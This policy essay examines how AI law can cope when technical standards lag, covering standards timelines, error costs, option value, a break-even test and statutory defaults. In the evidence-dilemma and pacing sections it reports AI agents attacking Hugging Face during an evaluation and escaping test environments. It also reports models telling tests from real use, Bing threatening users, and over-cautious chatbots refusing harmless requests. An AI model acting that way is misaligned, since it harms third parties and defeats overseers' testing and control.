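# Fallback rules for AI safety when consensus standards arrive too late

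## What consensus standards do in AI law and why they come late

In artificial intelligence law, a legislature usually writes a duty in general terms, and a committee of specialists writes the technical document that gives the duty its detail. That document is a consensus standard if the members of a standards body have agreed on it under the body's own procedures. The arrangement is old, and it works tolerably well for lifts, toys and medical devices, which change slowly enough for a committee to keep up. Problems arise when the law is in place before the document is written.

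The European Union's AI Act, for example, has rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The company behind such a system has to run a risk management process, take "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks it finds, and bring the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure for that level. If a firm's CV-sorting software rejects qualified women slightly more often than qualified men, the Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable or whose test data should be used to measure it. It leaves such questions to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and those have run behind schedule. Until they exist, the firm, its assessor and the regulator each have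 to guess, and their guesses may well differ.

A fallback rule is one that applies because the intended standard does not yet exist. It is also a provisional rule if whoever adopts it announces from the start that they intend to replace, renew or end it later.

### How a standard gets made

Procedures differ between standards bodies, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* summarizes them all in six stages. The international process is the easiest to follow because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint rulebook with deadlines for nearly every step.

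A national standards body typically proposes the standard. The committee's participating members then have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. Under the current rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026), approval requires a two-thirds majority, and at least four or five members, depending on the committee's size, must promise to supply experts. A working group of those experts writes the draft and revises it until they agree. ISO explains that they serve as individuals, not as national delegates. The rulebook sets no fixed length for this stage.

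The draft next goes to the full committee, whose members get between 8 and 16 weeks to comment. The committee has to answer every comment and may circulate further drafts until its chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus here means that most participants agree and no major group with a stake in the subject keeps up its objections on a point of substance. An objector has no veto, but the committee's leaders must hear out sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it. The draft then goes to the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to all the national bodies, including those not on the committee. Two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If the enquiry leads to technical changes, a final draft usually goes out for a six-week yes-or-no vote on the same thresholds. Publication follows within six weeks.

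The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. The rules also allow up to 50 weeks of handling time: 16 to finalise the text once the committee agrees, 16 more after the enquiry, 12 to send out the final draft and 6 to publish. Together these come to about 20 months, not counting drafting and debate. A project that has not reached the final-vote stage after 36 months lapses automatically, though its committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. A standard can therefore take about four and a half years from the day it becomes a project and still be within the rules.

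Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, follow a similar course. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* describes a process that begins with a proposal, followed by drafting by consensus, a public enquiry open to anyone interested and, if needed, a formal vote. An internal CEN timetable, *BT N 8140*, allows 28.5 months from start to finished text, with one optional nine-month extension. About half of the 28.5 months comes after the public enquiry closes. CEN reports that most of its standards take three years.

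At a session of the European Parliament's internal market committee with Commission vice-president Stéphane Séjourné on 24 March 2026, politicians cited a much longer average of eight years. CEN-CENELEC replied that this does not describe most projects today, and that part of any improvement depends on the Commission. Both sides could have a point if they are measuring different periods. A harmonised standard begins with a Commission request and gains its legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN's 28.5 months excludes at least the citation.

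CEN tells its drafters that the work is slow because the experts are busy and weighing every opinion takes time, even when things go well. The stages also run in sequence, so a committee can seldom make up a delay. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* lists some remedies. The formal vote now lasts four weeks. From early 2027, working groups may start drafting while the ballot on the project is still open, and a committee may publish straight after a positive enquiry if it makes no technical changes. AI standards on disputed subjects will probably attract technical changes, so this last shortcut is least useful for the most disputed standards. ISO and IEC committees can also publish a Technical Specification, a lighter product, after an eight-week ballot while the subject is still developing.

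### What the law does with a standard

European product law mostly relies on a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, the law treats a company that follows it as meeting the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to argue from the text of the statute that it complies. When there is no cited standard, every company has to do this, which is presumably hardest for small ones.

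American agencies more often use incorporation by reference. An agency names a particular edition of a standard in its regulation, and that edition becomes as binding as if the agency had printed its text there. Federal rules limit this effect to the edition the agency approved, so if a standards body updates the standard, the old edition remains legally binding until the agency amends its regulation.

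A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it follows a named standard. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise complied with either ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. If the named document is vague, a company can get this protection while doing very little.

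Courts also treat standards as evidence of reasonable care in ordinary negligence cases. Following a standard helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In the classic American case on industry practice, *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for sending out tugs without working radio receivers, although most of the industry did the same. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Without an AI standard, a court has to rely on expert witnesses and on what developers already do. For the largest developers, that includes their frontier AI frameworks, which are their written policies for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from their own models. These frameworks vary a good deal in quality.

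### The pace of model releases

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, though several laws define the term by the computing power used to train it. R&D World (2026) reports that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The magazine attributes the figures to an unnamed tracker, so they need to be verified.

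The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index and lists the release date of each model. OpenAI's numbered releases from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 came 56, 28, 49 and 77 days apart. Models from any lab set new records on the index on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April and 9 June 2026. Counting from the previous record in December, the median gap between records was 48 days. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports from the same index that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for roughly a year, and by Epoch AI's count no model since has led for much more than three months. All three measurements give a typical interval of about seven weeks.

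At 49 days per release, a single lab would bring out about 17 frontier models during CEN's 28.5-month timetable. But many releases are small steps, and a standard on how a company organises risk management doesn't need rewriting for each of them. A standard that contains a test, or a threshold for a specific ability, is much more likely to become outdated, because models may have passed the threshold before the final vote. Epoch AI's index was 126 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 162 in June 2026, and since September 2024 it has risen about 14 points a year.

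Some officials already work on shorter timelines than standards bodies do. Under the US executive order of 2 June 2026, the government asks developers for voluntary access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. That period is shorter than the six-week final vote on an international standard.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Faster ballots would remove only part of the delay, because specialists have no agreed answer to some questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the steps of conventional risk management to find where frontier AI causes difficulty.

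The CV-sorting firm had to decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits. In the United States, an aircraft failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, meaning levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. But capability is only a proxy for harm, because it doesn't account for who might want to misuse the model or what obstacles they would face.

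Developers also lack an agreed baseline. They often report marginal risk, the additional risk compared with some reference point, which may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. If developers only compare each new model with the last one, total risk can rise a lot even if each increase looks small.

Ziosi and colleagues label each open problem by its cause, which can be missing scientific consensus, a clash between frontier AI and established risk management, or poor implementation of things people already agree on. For the planning stage, which covers scope, objectives and criteria, they attribute five of the ten problems they list to the clash, five to poor implementation and none to missing scientific consensus. This is a little surprising, because they generally put so much weight on the lack of stable scientific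 consensus. They class comparable risk measurement, including baselines, as an implementation problem, which suggests that a government could do some good just by choosing a baseline and making everyone use it. Acceptance criteria look harder, because a government could pick a number but would have no agreed method for telling whether a model meets it.

Specialists also disagree about methods that companies have already adopted. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases drop much of the original method. Engineers build a safety case from the start of development through to decommissioning,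 but AI safety cases are mostly written once the model exists and rest on testers' failure to find anything dangerous in it. Feakins and colleagues liken this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests. They accept that AI is new but think the older lessons still apply. A committee writing a safety-case standard for AI now would have to settle this disagreement first.

### Three kinds of lateness

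Some standards are late because they are still being written, as with the European standards for high-risk AI. These standards have authors and a rough completion date, so a fallback rule only needs to apply until they are finished.

A finished standard can also be out of date. ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, both date from 2023, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that their drafters did most of the work before general-purpose models emerged and mainly had narrow systems in mind. This problem is easier to overlook than a missing standard because the law appears to have the standard it needs. A safe harbour tied to such a standard still applies, so it rewards companies for precautions that suit a different kind of product.

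The hardest case is a finished, current standard that still can't measure what matters. ISO/IEC 42001 lists objectives such as accountability, transparency and having enough AI expertise. An auditor could confirm every one of them without learning how likely a model is to do serious harm. Capability thresholds have a similar gap, because performance tests alone do not reveal some risks, including those to fundamental rights. Neither hurrying the standards committee nor waiting for it solves this problem, so until measurement improves, a rule has to rest on something other than a test score.

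A government in any of these positions has roughly five choices:

- Wait for the standard, and either postpone the general duty or let it stand without detail.
- Write a statutory default, a duty or ban in the law itself that applies on its own if the regulator or standards body has not acted.
- Issue an interim or emergency rule, which can bind companies before the public has commented on it.
- Order one company to stop, or to hold back one model.
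- Adopt a stopgap specification, such as the common specifications that the European Commission can write itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing.

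## Deciding whether to wait or to act: the costs of each error

Before a standard exists, a government can make two kinds of mistake. It can adopt a rule that burdens harmless activity or commits companies to the wrong method, or it can go without a rule while preventable harm occurs. Lawyers and economists call the first a false positive and the second a false negative. For CV-sorting software, a false positive might be a compulsory bias test that costs a lot and measures nothing useful. A false negative might be two years in which the software rejects qualified women and nobody has to test it for bias.

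The European Union recently chose to wait when it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. American officials chose to act in June 2026, and the developer Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). Either choice could be a mistake, so it helps to ask which mistake would do more harm and which would be harder to undo.

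### Which mistake lasts longer

The best-known answer comes from competition law, where *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) argued that courts should lean towards tolerating business practices they do not understand. If a court wrongly permits a harmful practice, high monopoly prices eventually attract competitors and the loss shrinks, whereas wrongly condemning a useful practice sets a precedent that threatens every other firm using it, and the benefits may never return. Mistaken bans also persist because some businesses come to depend on them. Companies accused of breaking a ban usually deny it instead of explaining why the practice is useful, so judges seldom hear the evidence that might change their minds.

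Easterbrook's claim that mistaken bans tend to last fits AI fairly well. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule have little reason to want it lifted for their rivals, and a company that avoids a forbidden practice produces no evidence that the practice was harmless. His claim that markets correct mistaken leniency fits less well. Customers abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, but no market mechanism returns stolen hospital records or recalls a model that people have already downloaded. If the harm falls on people who aren't its customers, the developer's sales may not suffer. Easterbrook's presumption therefore suits rules on product quality much better than rules on cyberattacks or serious accidents.

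Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, regards error cost analysis as a neutral tool but thinks antitrust conservatives have tilted it by overstating how common and serious false positives are and understating false negatives. In AI, the tilt might go the other way. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the costs of delay often multiply, because a failure can spread from one connected system to the next, while the costs of early safeguards mostly add up. That seems plausible for a model that helps run a power grid, but less so for one that ranks CVs, where one employer's error does not usually cause another's.

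Rules can also do harm by demanding too much. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI forbids so many kinds of output that it sets a zero-risk standard nobody can meet, and that providers respond by making their chatbots refuse harmless requests. Providers have reason to do this, since a needless refusal hurts them less than a violation. The size of the loss is harder to judge. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been closing the gap with American ones, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The measures evidently did not stop technical progress, though users may still get worse answers.

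### Irreversibility can favour either side

Economists have a more precise way to compare acting now with acting later. It began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the basic model. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now or leave it alone and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land is worth undeveloped.

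Suppose, for illustration, that developing a piece of land earns 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. Undeveloped land earns nothing in the first period and is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 in the second. An owner who ignores the chance to learn which it will be compares 60 for developing now with an expected 50 for leaving the land alone, and so develops. But an owner who waits to find out can preserve the land if it is worth 100 and develop it for 50 if it is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 75 on average, compared with 60 for developing now.

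The difference of 25 between 75 and 50 is the option value, also called quasi-option value. It equals E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]), where D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E is the expected value. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the answer can't do worse on average than choosing before.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found the same effect for a firm deciding whether to build a factory whose cost it can't recover, and Fisher shows that the two models are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD gives the same three conditions in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

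Opponents of early regulation can use this argument, since a rule makes companies and regulators spend money they won't get back. But Arrow and Fisher used it to argue for protecting land from development. Releasing a downloadable model resembles building on the land, while setting up a compliance system resembles building the factory. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) models both kinds of irreversibility together and concludes that they "work in opposite directions".

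In his basic model, a government can pay a one-off, unrecoverable cost to end emissions of a pollutant for good, while the harm done by each unit of the pollutant changes randomly over time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a level of harm at which the government should act. Uncertainty multiplies that trigger by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the harm fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4% a year, no trend in the harm and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the level given by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The trigger is lower when the damage lasts longer. At the same discount rate, it is half as high for a pollutant that never dissipates as for one that decays at 4% a year, so in this example the two effects would cancel out.

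The doubling assumes that the policy is permanent and that its whole cost is sunk. A provisional rule avoids some of this, but only if officials can actually drop it. Pindyck notes that policy is seldom a now-or-never choice and that governments can start with something limited. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, counts political inflexibility alongside sunk costs as a reason for caution, and reports that this economic irreversibility often outweighs the irreversibility of environmental damage. That ranking may not hold for AI, but a "temporary" rule that no legislature would repeal should be counted as permanent.

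### A break-even test

A government can make a rough comparison with six quantities:

- T is the number of months until the standard arrives.
- λ (lambda) is the chance of a serious event in any one month.
- L is the cost of such an event.
- r is the share of the risk that the rule would remove.
- c is the monthly cost of the rule.
- K is the one-off cost of setting the rule up and later switching to the standard.

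The government should act if

T(λLr − c) > K.

Without a rule, the expected loss is λL a month. The rule removes a share r of that loss and costs c a month to run, so its net monthly gain is λLr − c. Over T months, the total gain has to exceed K.

In an invented example, λ is 0.2% a month and L is $1 billion, so the expected loss is $2 million a month. A rule that removes 25% of the risk saves $0.5 million a month and costs $0.3 million a month to run, for a net saving of $0.2 million a month. If K is $3 million, the rule pays for itself after 15 months. The table changes one figure at a time.

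| Invented case | Loss avoided per month | Net gain per month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $0.5m | $0.2m | 15 months |
| K falls to $1m | $0.5m | $0.2m | 5 months |
| λ falls to 0.1% | $0.25m | −$0.05m | never |
| r rises to 50% | $1m | $0.7m | about 4 months |
| L rises to $10bn | $5m | $4.7m | about 3 weeks |

The base-case rule comes out $2.7 million ahead if the standard takes the 28.5 months in CEN's timetable, but loses $0.6 million if the committee finishes within a year. T should include only the months when the rule would be in force, so a rule that takes nine months to write loses nine months of benefit. Officials can reduce K by keeping the rule close to the draft standard, so that companies don't have to build one compliance system and then replace it.

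### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

The simple test treats the decision as final, but a government can also wait for more information. Suppose the standard is 24 months away, and officials think λ is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.1% and will learn which after six months. With K at $3 million, waiting and then adopting the rule only if the risk is high is worth $0.3 million on average. Adopting it now and dropping it if the risk turns out to be low loses $0.75 million, so they should wait. With K at $1 million, the two options are worth about the same, $1.3 million for waiting and $1.25 million for acting now. At $0.5 million, acting now is better, which is the main advantage of a cheap, easily replaced rule.

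All of this assumes that the answer arrives in month six whatever the government does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes it. This assumption often won't hold for AI. If companies only report incidents when a rule requires it, a government that waits six months will learn nothing in that time. In the $1 million case, acting now is still worth $1.25 million, because the rule produces the information officials need to decide whether to keep it. Adopting the same rule six months later, and dropping it after another six months if the risk turns out to be low, is worth only $0.65 million.

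A company deciding whether to adopt AI faces a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares committing now, waiting, and running a small pilot to learn something before committing. It also warns that a sequence of decisions is an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision still to make. A narrow reporting duty that ends on a fixed date would probably qualify as a pilot, but a broad duty with a vague promise of review probably wouldn't.

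### What the test leaves out

Nobody knows λ. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject any estimate of the probability of catastrophe from highly capable AI, because there is no past data to calibrate it. It helps a little to calculate how high λ must be for the rule to be worthwhile. With the base-case figures and a 24-month wait, the threshold is 0.17% a month, or about 2% a year, so officials only have to judge whether the yearly chance is above or below one in fifty. If informed people's estimates range from one in a thousand to one in five, the test shows what they disagree about but does not settle it.

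The test also counts a dollar the same no matter who loses it. A cost of $0.3 million a month is trivial for three large laboratories but may ruin a few small firms. The losses of job applicants whom bad software turns away don't appear in any budget. Exempting small firms would reduce c, but it might also reduce r if their products cause much of the harm.

A rule can also make people feel safer than they are. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. It also warns that finding no risk in testing does not show that the risk is low. If a company passes a required test and its customers or regulators then relax their own checks, r could be negative. At minus 5%, the base-case rule would lose $0.4 million a month, excluding the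 set-up cost.

Finally, a rule can entrench the companies that are already ahead, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. That effect may outlast the rule, so a monthly figure does not capture it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises this concern about the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down AI development. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced a more detailed version in November, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much.

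### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to act early or wait.

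One answer is to wait. The legal scholar McGinnis thinks regulation aimed at existential risk would obstruct AI's extraordinary benefits, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which disputes the case for waiting. On his view, the threat is neither imminent nor likely, and regulators should act when they know more. This assumes that regulators will learn more in the meantime, which Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

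Some researchers distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what companies may build or release, and process rules, which require companies to document, report and allow inspections. Thin evidence may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a poor reason to postpone process rules, which produce the evidence. The distinction is convincing, and it narrows the disagreement. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, but a reporting duty that expires in two years commits a government to very little.

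Another response to the dilemma is to decide now what to do if certain evidence appears. Frontier AI frameworks already contain such if-then commitments. For example, a developer commits to adding specified safeguards if a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed such a threshold. A government could write a fallback rule the same way, but the rule would also rely on tests that may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

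### The case for restraint and the case for early action

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a good case for restraint in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* because they take AI's power seriously. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will decide how fast society feels the effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also argues that the spread of a technology lags behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. If they are right, λ rises much more slowly than benchmark scores, and a standard several model releases behind does less harm than it seems.

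Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A rule for a few developers would then remove only a small share of the risk, and a government might do better to strengthen the institutions that have to withstand misuse. They add that preserving the status quo also does harm, as with resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. In the break-even test, c should therefore include benefits that people never receive, which are easy to miss because nobody reports them to the regulator as losses. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself.

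The weak point in this argument is that the bottlenecks mostly slow down people who follow the rules. A hospital needs approval before it relies on an AI diagnosis, but a criminal group can attack the hospital without it. The risk of misuse could therefore rise almost as fast as AI capabilities, even if the benefits do not.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time". This is an option-value argument for acting early, since the tools take time to build and a government that starts only when it needs them will be too late.

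In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks it made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. They can learn more from today's models, so he now thinks extra time would be useful. Fisher's condition that a delay is valuable only if somebody learns from it applies here too.

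Amodei was also reacting to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If L is $200 billion and the other base-case figures stay the same, the rule avoids $100 million of expected loss a month. With a loss this large, almost any rule passes the test, including bad ones, so the decision depends mainly on whether the rule would work. Amodei's damage estimate is not evidence of that. It is also one executive's guess, though he has a better view of the technology than most.

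Those who want early action disagree about how much time they need. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause and proposes legislation that includes a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks the risk will stay high without many years of slowdown, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. According to Axios, the main obstacles are that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a slowdown by America alone might hand the lead to China. The second would reduce r as well as raise c.

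These objections carry weight against a rule that holds back models across the industry, but almost none against a rule that makes companies report incidents and keep test records. Reporting and record-keeping cost little and would help settle the dispute about λ, so the case for requiring them early is much stronger.

### Signs that the decision was wrong

A quiet period provides little evidence about the level of risk. If the chance of a disaster is 0.2% a month, there is a 95% chance that none happens in two years. At 0.1%, it is 98%. Officials who began with equal odds on the two figures should still be at about 49 to 51 after two uneventful years. A single disaster would only move them to about two to one in favour of the higher figure. They need warning signs that appear more often than disasters, and they should write down their estimates of T, λ, r and c when they decide, so they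 can check them later.

If a government has chosen to wait, near misses are the most useful sign that waiting is a mistake, especially those that a rule already under discussion would have caught. The government should also worry if developers' own tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. A slipping timetable matters even if nothing goes wrong, because waiting may be right when the standard is 12 months away but wrong once it is 24 months away. If officials end the wait with no better evidence than they had at the start, they gained nothing by waiting.

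If a government acted, the clearest bad sign is that companies pass every required check without changing a product, since r is then probably close to zero. The rule may also be doing little if similar companies outside it, in another country or just below its size threshold, have near misses at the same rate, though this comparison is rough. Small firms may leave the market or withhold products while the largest carry on. The finished standard may use a method so different that companies have to discard most of what they built. Once the standard arrives, companies that have already paid to comply with the fallback rule may also lobby to keep it, as Easterbrook would have predicted.

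## Writing the default into the statute

A legislature that expects a technical standard to run late can decide in advance what will apply until it arrives. A deadline for the regulator does little on its own. In a 1985 study, the Environmental Law Institute and the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only about 14% of the deadlines in its statutes. People affected by a missed deadline can sue, but the court will usually just set a new one. Until the agency finishes, companies have no standard to meet unless the statute contains a default.

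### Hammer clauses

In American law, a hammer clause is a default that takes effect when an agency misses a deadline. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 8 November 1990, which led to the "Nutrition Facts" panel on American food, has a mild one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 12 months to propose detailed rules and 24 months to finish them. If it didn't finish in time, its proposals would count as the final rules.

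The FDA published proposals in November 1991 but missed the second deadline because the health and agriculture secretaries were still arguing about the label's design. President George H. W. Bush settled the argument in December 1992, and the final rules came out on 6 January 1993. Under the default clause, the proposals were legally the rules for the two months after the deadline, but this had little effect on companies, which had until 1994 to put the new panel on their products. The clause probably mattered more in the argument between the secretaries, since blocking the final rules would have left the FDA's own draft in force.

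A year later the hammer provision applied to a question of substance. In October 1993 the FDA had proposed letting supplement makers state that folic acid lowers the risk of certain birth defects. The agency missed its deadline of 31 December, so the proposal, which happened to be sound, became law as it stood. The FDA did not replace it with a fuller rule until March 1996.

Congress wrote a much harsher clause into the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. It banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste, one group of wastes at a time, unless the EPA had first set a treatment standard that the waste could meet. The ban reached solvents and dioxins in November 1986 and the last group in May 1990. If the EPA missed its deadline for either of two groups in between, companies could still use a landfill that met tighter construction requirements, provided the waste's producer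 certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. From May 1990, listed waste with no treatment standard could not go into the ground.

The EPA issued a rule by each of these dates. It published the solvent rule one day early and signed the last rule on the day it was due. But the speed weakened the rules. The agency left some wastes under the milder restriction for a while and gave companies extra time where the country had too little treatment capacity. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down part of the last rule because it would have let companies comply for some wastes by diluting them.

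The Clean Air Act's section 112(j), added in 1990, worked less well. The EPA had until November 2000 to limit toxic air pollution from every industrial category on its list. If it missed the date for a category, each large plant in that category had to apply for a permit 18 months later. The permit office, usually a state agency, then had to write limits for that plant alone that were equivalent to what the EPA's standard would have required.

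The EPA missed the deadline for dozens of categories. Just before the applications fell due in May 2002, it split them into two parts, the first asking only for basic information. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and a settlement tied the due dates for the second part to new deadlines for the missing standards, which the EPA finished in 2004. Few plants got individual limits. The main exception was boilers, whose national standard a court threw out in 2007. North Carolina, for example, then wrote limits into boiler permits while the EPA worked on a replacement.

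A statutory default is easy to weaken if it depends on paperwork from the agency that is late. Under both the landfill ban and section 112(j), companies wanted the EPA to finish its work. The EPA could not postpone the landfill ban, but section 112(j) took effect through application forms that the agency controlled.

### General duties and negligence

A legislature can also write a duty broad enough to apply without any standard. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Since a 1973 appeals court decision, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that there was a feasible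 way to reduce it.

No OSHA standard covers work with killer whales. After one killed a SeaWorld trainer in 2010, the agency used the general duty clause to require barriers or distance between trainers and whales during shows, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. SeaWorld's safety programme helped the agency's case by showing that the company knew the animals were dangerous.

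The general duty clause works badly when the hazard is a matter of degree. OSHA had no heat standard when a roofing worker died after working on a hot day in 2012, so it cited his employer under the clause. In 2019 the commission that reviews OSHA citations vacated this one, mainly because OSHA had not proved that the conditions that day amounted to a hazard. Without a numeric limit, OSHA had to argue after the death about how much heat was hazardous.

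A general duty on AI developers would produce both kinds of case. A company whose agents escape from a test environment and attack somebody else's servers would have trouble claiming that nobody recognised the hazard. But whether a model gives "too much" help with a chemical weapon is more like the heat case. The duty could also make developers less candid, because if a frontier AI framework counts as proof that a developer recognised a danger, its lawyers may want the framework to describe fewer dangers.

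Negligence law is a general duty created by courts rather than a legislature. The *T.J. Hooper* case concerned tugs that lost two coal barges in a gale in March 1928. With a cheap radio set, their crews could have heard the forecast and taken shelter, as others did. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand expressed the reasoning as a formula. A defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the loss. A court makes much the same comparison as the break-even test for a fallback rule, but for one company and after somebody has been hurt.

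California's suit against OpenAI is testing how far general law can govern AI safety. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, the court will have to decide, without an agreed standard, how securely a developer should contain its agents during an evaluation. It may not be enough for OpenAI to show that other laboratories took the same precautions.

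The suit also shows the limits of this kind of fallback. It began four months after the attack, and any judgment could take years. It concerns one company and one failure, so other developers will have to guess how it applies to them. Damages deter only up to what the defendant can pay, which may be far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in Amodei's botnet scenario.

### Adopting a private standard along with its updates

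When a decent private standard already exists, a legislature can make it law and arrange for the law to follow its revisions. Congress did this for toys in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 14 August 2008, using F963, a voluntary standard from the American standards body ASTM International. Most of it became a binding federal rule 180 days after the Act passed, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission did not have to write anything.

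The Act also covers updates, which ordinary incorporation by reference does not. When ASTM revises the standard, it notifies the commission, which has 90 days to reject the change on the ground that it does not improve safety. If the commission does not object, the revision becomes binding 180 days after the notice. The 2023 edition took effect this way in April 2024. When the 2008 edition dropped the section on toy chests, for example, the commission objected and kept the old section in force.

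Under this arrangement, the experts' latest version takes effect if the regulator does nothing. The weak point is the private committee. If it stops revising the standard, the law doesn't change, and if manufacturers dominate it, they largely write their own rule. The commission can veto a bad revision, but the veto doesn't help when the committee produces no revision at all.

The toy law's testing requirement took effect later than its safety standard. Manufacturers had to have children's products tested by accredited laboratories, but the duty began only after the commission had published accreditation requirements for that type of product. The commission published the toy requirements in August 2011 and began enforcing the testing duty at the end of that year, nearly three years after the toy standard became binding.

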